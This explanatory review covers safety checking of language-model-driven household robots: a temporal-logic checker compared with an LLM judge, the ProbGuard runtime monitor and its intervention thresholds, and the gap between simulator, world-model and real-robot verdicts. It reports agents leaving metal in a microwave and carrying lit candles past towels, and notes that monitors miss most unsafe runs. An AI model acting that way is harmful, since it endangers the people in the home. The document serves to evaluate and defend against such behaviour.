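In one example, which the team also tried with a real robot arm, there is metal in the microwave before the robot starts heating food. In the simulator, the metal is a spoon. The agent with the judge left the spoon inside in all three rounds. The agent with the checker moved it to the countertop in the second round.

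Both kinds of feedback helped the agent complete its tasks, but the counterexamples improved safety about twice as much. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the checker that provides the feedback also decides whether the revised run is safe. That's fine as long as the rules cover the hazards that matter, but the experiment can't show whether the agent also became safer in ways the rules don't cover.

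If the agent started from Opus 4.7's usual safety rate of 55.0%, the improvement of 10.8 points would raise it to 65.8%. About a third of the runs would still break a rule, even though the agent had seen the exact steps that went wrong.

### How good was the judge?

The judge recognised 95% of the safe trajectories but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by flagging the wrong part as unsafe.

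A warning from the judge is some evidence of a hazard, since it raised a false alarm on only 5% of the safe trajectories and correctly identified the problem in about 17% of the unsafe ones. *SENTINEL* is therefore a bit too harsh in describing the judge's feedback as essentially uncorrelated with the actual hazards. But the judge's approval is almost no evidence of safety. If 45% of trajectories are unsafe, as with Opus 4.7, up to 42% of those the judge calls safe are actually unsafe.

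The paper doesn't specify who decided which trajectories were unsafe. Two experts labelled the hazards of the objects, which is a different task. If SENTINEL's own checker supplied the correct answers, the comparison favours the checker, because every disagreement counts as a mistake by the judge. For example, the checker would report a candle 0.45 m from a towel as unsafe even if there were a wall between them. A judge's verdict of "safe" would be right about the fire risk but would be counted as a miss.

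Language-model judges have done much better on written plans. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which judges found up to 90% of the errors in plans for household robots, with no false alarms in the best case. They consider the study at high risk of bias, so its results aren't conclusive. But a missing step in a text is plausibly easier to spot than a bottle that passes too close to a cabinet.

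### A controller that puts out the candle

GPT-5 did particularly badly at carrying candles. The team gave it 20 tasks in which the robot has to pick up a lit candle in a bathroom and place it on a surface such as a shelf. In 100 runs, it never did this without breaking a rule. The controller chose the route without considering safety, so the robot carried the flame straight past towels and toilet paper.

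The team therefore added a simple safety check to the controller. Before each movement, the controller checks for flammable objects within a fixed radius in the robot's view. If it detects one while the robot is holding a lit candle, the robot puts out the candle and then continues with its original actions.

This worked in some scenes but failed in most of the 20 tasks. The robot didn't detect towels outside the camera's view, for example when it was facing the wrong way. The check also did nothing about other hazards in the same tasks, such as bumping into an open door. Even when it works, it isn't always what the user wants, since a person who asks for a candle on the table may need the light.

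The check's radius also matters. If it were 0.5 m, the same as the rule's, the robot would already have broken the rule by the time it reacted. The three-zone example used a wider radius to avoid this.

### Predicting a violation from 30 runs

SENTINEL checks a run after it has finished. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use recorded runs to predict violations while the agent is still working. Their method has five steps:

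1. Run the agent 30 times on a task and record the states.
2. Reduce each state to a few true-or-false values, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
3. Count how often each combination of values follows each of the others, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Calculate the probability of staying safe from each combination.
5. During a new run, look up the current combination and intervene if its probability is below a threshold.

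The third step produces a Markov chain, which is a graph where the probability of each transition depends only on the current state. In *ProbGuard*'s example, when the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off, it switches the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or about 17%. The safety rule in CTL is AG ¬unsafe, which requires all paths to be safe. The program uses the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that a path is safe, rather than to check whether all paths are.

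Unlike a merged tree, the chain can include transitions that never occurred in the recordings, because the program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the developers consider possible. Suppose the agent left a certain state 20 times, always for one of two safe states, and a third, unsafe state is also possible. The chain then gives the unsafe state a probability of 1/23, or about 4%. This keeps the monitor from treating an unseen accident as impossible, but the 4% comes from the added 1, since the agent never moved to the unsafe state in the recordings.

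The chain also merges states with the same labels, so it has the same problem as the merged graph in the kitchen example. Wang and colleagues say that the information the labels leave out is a main threat to their results.

The monitor was tested on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, an existing safety benchmark. The agent was based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. A higher threshold makes it intervene more often.

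| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, threshold 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, threshold 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks. Stopping 94% of all runs at random would have prevented 94% of the completed tasks, so the predictions helped only a little. Warnings worked better, reducing unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%, probably because the agent could fix the problem and continue.

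Thirty runs per task is far too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that a household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for them to be 95% confident that the predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The range is wide because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the prediction, and some tasks are much more sensitive to this than others. The calculation assumes that the labels contain everything that influences the agent's next step.

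The agent's temperature was 0, so some of the 30 runs may have been close to copies of each other.

The team also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The abstract reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. The 15.84-second warning was the best result from seven scenarios at a threshold of 0.3, and in three of the others the warning came less than a second ahead. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gave earlier warnings in several scenarios but also caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. Similar false alarms may explain why the stricter thresholds stopped so many household runs that would have gone well.

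### How much other evidence is there?

ProbGuard is the only probabilistic method among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. They also rated the certainty of the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a rating system from medical research. Seven claims, each based on one or two studies in narrow domains, got the lowest rating, "very low". The other two got "moderate".

SENTINEL isn't among the review's 38 studies, but that is little reason to doubt its quality. When three members of the review team repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review didn't include, ten of which were available at the time of the original search. The review is useful for showing how limited the evidence is, but its list of studies is incomplete.

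A study of software agents that carry out transactions for customers supports judging agents by the joint rate, the share of tasks they complete both correctly and safely. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the joint rate was below 5% because the agents found other unsafe ways to continue. Household robots may behave differently, but counting only blocked actions wouldn't reveal this problem in either kind of agent.

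Other benchmarks for embodied agents mostly measure different things. SafeAgentBench, which has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, tests whether an agent refuses dangerous instructions. According to *SENTINEL*, the best agent in the original study completed 69% of the safe tasks but refused only 5% of the hazardous ones. An agent that refuses every dangerous request could still act unsafely on a harmless one, for example by carrying a candle past the towels when asked to tidy the bathroom.

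Yang's thesis describes the experiment most similar to SENTINEL's, an earlier VirtualHome benchmark that uses LTL and CTL. Yang also co-authored the SENTINEL paper, so the thesis isn't an independent test of the method.

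## Does a verdict from the simulator hold for the physical robot?

A verdict from the simulator doesn't necessarily hold for the physical robot, which may behave differently from the simulated one. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. It can cause false alarms, which are violations in simulation that wouldn't happen on the physical robot, and it can hide violations that would.

| Source of the difference | False alarm | Missed violation |
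|---|---|---|
| Contact physics | A nudged glass tips over in the simulator, but a real one would slide | The simulated glass slides, but a real one would tip over |
| Perception | The agent overlooks a towel in a crude simulated image | Glare hides the towel from the real camera |
| Movement | The simulated arm swings too wide and hits a cabinet | The real gripper loses its hold on a bottle |
| Missing objects or people | The simulator lacks the person who would have switched the stove off | The simulator lacks the child who reaches for the pan |
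| Start state | Paper lies beside the simulated burner but not the real one | Paper lies beside the real burner but not the simulated one |

More accurate physics in the simulator would help mainly with the first and third rows. Because of the gap between the simulator and the robot, a counterexample from the merged tree is conclusive only for the simulator, though it is a strong reason to test the same situation on hardware.

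The gap between simulated and physical behavior can be larger for vision-language agents, because a slightly different camera image can lead to an action that appears in none of the simulated rollouts. With a text-only agent, the physical robot at least attempts the same actions as the simulated one.

### A can in the microwave

The microwave example is *SENTINEL*'s only test on a physical robot, a Franka arm mounted on a table. The task was to heat corn without leaving metal in the microwave, which already held an aluminium can. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a safe plan that took the can out first and an unsafe plan that heated the corn without removing it. The team ran both plans in AI2-THOR, with a spoon in place of the can, and then on the arm. The verdicts matched, since the unsafe plan left metal in the microwave both times.

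*SENTINEL* attributes this match to the plan-level abstraction that the two settings share, and doesn't present it as measured transfer. That reading is right because, as long as every action works, whether the can is still inside depends only on whether the plan includes taking it out, not on the arm's exact path. A rule about keeping a candle 0.5 m from a towel would have been a much harder test. The arm apparently didn't even have to switch the microwave on, because the task counted as complete once the food was inside and the door was closed.

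The case shows that an engineer can apply the same rule to a simulated and a real scene, but two plans in one scene are too few to tell how often the verdicts would agree. The team leaves for future work a larger study with perception noise, unmodelled physics and imprecise movement.

### From simulation to a test track

An early experiment with a self-driving car measured how well simulated and physical results agreed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed simulation of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation.

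The safety rule was G(distance > 2.5 m), measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so the rule leaves little room between the bumper and the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% broke the rule. The team picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
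|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was useful for choosing tests, because 5 of 8 track runs of cases labelled unsafe in simulation broke the rule, one of them with a collision, compared with 1 of 15 runs of cases labelled safe. But that one run shows that a safe verdict can be wrong, and the other 3 runs of unsafe cases show that an unsafe verdict can be too. The sample is also small. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of safe verdicts that fail on the track would be 0.2% to 32%. The runs repeated only seven cases, which the team chose deliberately.

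In the case of the missed violation, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two clearly safe cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 m on the first run but stayed 6.36 m and 5.73 m away on the next two. The distance in a single simulated run was therefore a poor guide to how safe the case was. Nearby settings were a better guide, since small changes to the pedestrian's timing led to violations. Testers can therefore repeat a simulated run that shows no violation with slightly different starting conditions.

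Fremont and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. A person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out. The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one, and the driving software ran on different computers. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly.

They also looked at why the car failed in the six unsafe track runs. In the run that ended in a collision, the software didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A simulator with perfect physics but unrealistic sensor data could still have failed to reproduce the collision.

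Such tests take a lot of labor. It took about eight people half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs.

### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare simulated and real robot arms, mostly by how often they complete a task. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a robot arm that moves objects, every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired simulated and real episodes had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the real robot; the other 10 were the reverse.

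One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real robot easily pushed it out of place. One policy put an object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. A tester who knows this can correct the bin's mass in the simulator, but a simulated kitchen contains hundreds of objects whose properties might also be wrong.

*SO-101 Bench* concludes that success rates in simulation are an upper bound on real ones, and that comparisons between policies carry over to the physical robot. The bound holds for the benchmark's averages but not for every run, since ten episodes failed in simulation and succeeded on the physical robot. It also doesn't extend to safety, because a robot that is clumsier than its simulated version can break either more or fewer safety rules.

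Other studies report strong correlations between simulated and real success rates. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 across policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies for RoboWorld, a learned video simulator.

These are good results for choosing between policies, but a high correlation doesn't mean the verdicts agree. If a simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. A safety check needs agreement on individual runs, especially the rare bad ones.

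Some disagreements between simulated and physical results come from a faulty success check rather than the simulated physics. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the hand-written programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. In a bottle-shaking task, one program reports success when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it. Because that verdict is wrong even in simulation, testers should watch recordings of some accepted runs before attributing a disagreement to the reality gap.

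The simulated and real trials also have to end under the same conditions. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's control of simulated and real robots. Its simulated trials can end when the model runs out of time or calls, but its real trials have no such preset limit. This difference could change the verdict on a rule like "the stove must eventually go off". Each task has only three trials in each setting, so even if the true success rate were 50% in both, the two success counts would differ 69% of the time.

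### When the simulator is a video model

A learned world model is trained on examples to predict what happens next, instead of calculating it with hand-written physics. Many of these models generate video. The robot's policy chooses a movement, the model generates the camera images that would follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement.

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted the video model Veo 2 for this purpose in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. SO-101 Bench had the opposite bias, so testers can't assume that simulators always overestimate success.

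The team also used edited images to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, someone asks the robot to quickly grab a red block, and its gripper touches a person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop while scissors are lying on it. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A video model can therefore reveal real hazards without endangering anyone. To learn how many hazards the model misses, the team would have to test the real robot in scenes where the generated robot behaved safely.

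The videos last only eight seconds, and contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

Such a simulator needs outcome preservation, a term used in *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. A generated rollout has this property if it succeeds or fails as the real execution would have. If it doesn't, the robot may appear to succeed where it would really have failed.

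For safety rules, matching the real outcome isn't enough. Suppose the robot puts the candle on the shelf in both the video and reality, but passes close to a towel only in reality. The verdict on the candle rule is then different. A temporal-logic check needs a rollout in which the labels used in the rule match reality, in the right order, throughout the run.

A checker cannot detect a failure that is missing from the generated video, whatever logic it uses. If a real glass would break but the generated one stays intact, the label "broken" is false in every state, and the checker correctly reports that AG ¬broken holds for the video. Stricter formulas don't help because they use the same wrong labels, and more rollouts may repeat the same mistake. The model can also generate a recovery that would not happen in reality. If it shows the robot repairing a vase that the real robot could not repair,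 the checker wrongly treats that video as evidence for AG(broken → EF ¬broken).

World models fairly often show success in episodes that actually fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested two world models on 240 episodes, of which 144 were failures. An existing model, Ctrl-World, showed success in 26 of the failures (18%), and the new model did so in 12 (8%). The correct outcomes came from a physics simulator, so these figures don't include any further errors caused by differences between that simulator and a real robot.

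### Branching inside a world model

World models are attractive for building trees because they are easy to rewind. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded attempt by a real robot, returns to an earlier moment and generates several alternative continuations. This is similar to forking a simulator, but the branches can start from real camera images, which reduces the difference in start states. The paper uses the tree to train the robot, not to check safety rules.

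The generated branches contained useful information about the real world. The trained robot had an average success rate of 57.9% on three real tasks (removing blocks from a tower, throwing a ball into a bucket and tabletop curling), compared with 46.7% for a method that used the same world model but didn't go back to earlier decisions.

However, the predictions get worse as a rollout continues. When the team replayed recorded curling shots in the original world model, the average pixel error rose from 12.5 in the first quarter of the video to 23.7 in the last. In one video, the model moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, which would change the score. Updating the model with new real recordings reduced the error in the last quarter to 14.5. But the updated model was tested on recordings it had been trained on, so it may do less well on others.

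Luo and colleagues also checked whether the simulator could turn a failure into a success. They took eight failed attempts to remove a block and replayed each one five times. A second model that judges outcomes classified none of the 40 videos as a success. If all 40 were independent, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence. If replays of the same attempt always gave the same result, there would be only eight independent results, and the limit would be 31%.

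### Adding the gap to the rule

If a tester knows how large the simulator's error can be, they can make the rule stricter by that amount. Suppose the real distance between the candle and the towel is always at most g shorter than the simulated distance. If the simulated distance is always greater than 0.5 m + g, then the real distance is always greater than 0.5 m.

This margin is added to the one for movement between records. If the tester records the candle's position every 10 cm and g is 10 cm, the simulated distance must be greater than 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.65 m at every record.

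One way to find g is to run the same tasks in the simulator and on the robot, then compare the smallest distances. Wan and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin for later predictions. For a simulator, the procedure would be:

1. For each pair of runs, subtract the smallest real distance from the smallest simulated distance.
2. Sort the n results from lowest to highest.
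3. For 90% confidence, use the result at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

In six of the 23 track runs, the car came closer to the pedestrian than in simulation, by 3.91, 2.66, 1.38, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.12 m. When the runs are ranked from smallest to largest by how much closer the car came, position 22 of 23 gives a margin of 2.66 m, so the simulated distance would have to exceed 5.16 m. Two of the five safe cases would then fail, but the case with the missed violation would still pass. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.91 m and all five cases fail. The real confidence is lower than calculated because the runs aren't independent.

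A 90% margin can also be too small for 10% of new runs. For a stricter bound, Fremont and colleagues used the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest difference between two trajectories in both position and timing. Two trajectories that are identical except for one point that is 1 m off, or a delay of 1 second, have a distance of 1. A tester who knew an upper limit on this distance could transfer temporal-logic guarantees from the simulator to reality.

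The team measured the gap between simulation and reality for four track runs, after matching the simulated pedestrian's timing to the track. The average distance was 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. Even if the only error were 5 m in the car's position, the simulated distance would have to exceed 7.5 m for a guarantee, and none of the seven cases reached 6 m. The team therefore concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

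### How many real runs does it take?

Conformal prediction needs at least 9 paired runs for a 90% margin, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list. For 90% confidence that all five rollouts of a task stay within the margin, a 98% margin for each rollout is enough, and that takes at least 49 pairs. The pairs also have to resemble the later runs, so a margin measured in one laboratory kitchen doesn't cover a home with different floors, lighting and cupboards.

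A distance margin doesn't help with a rule like "no metal in the microwave", because the rule doesn't involve a distance. The tester can instead estimate how often the real robot breaks the rule. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few runs done both in simulation and on the real robot to produce a confidence interval for real performance.

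The basic correction takes the difference between the real and simulated violation rates in paired runs and adds it to the rate from the full set of simulated runs. Suppose 10% of 2,000 simulated runs break the rule. In 50 paired runs, the real robot breaks it 8 times (16%) and the simulated one 7 times (14%). The real rate is 2 percentage points higher, so the corrected estimate is 12%. The real runs alone would give 16%, but the simulated robot also broke the rule more often in these 50 situations than in the full set, which suggests that they were harder than average.

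The correction helps only if the simulator's verdicts match the real ones closely enough. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), pairing reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the paired outcomes are highly correlated, and not at all when the correlation is near zero. Replacing a yes-or-no result with a graded score can reduce the number further. In one comparison, researchers needed 80 trials to establish a difference between policies with yes-or-no results, but only 18 with a continuous score. For the candle rule, the tester could use the STL score.

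A margin measured in past runs may not hold in future ones, so the tester should state it as an assumption. Dinh and Holvoet do this for their drone by checking formulas of the form "assumptions → property". For the candle, the formula would be "if the real distance is never more than 10 cm below the simulated one, the candle never comes within 0.5 m of the towel". Engineers can test the assumption on the real robot, and if it is false, the simulator's passing verdict no longer applies.
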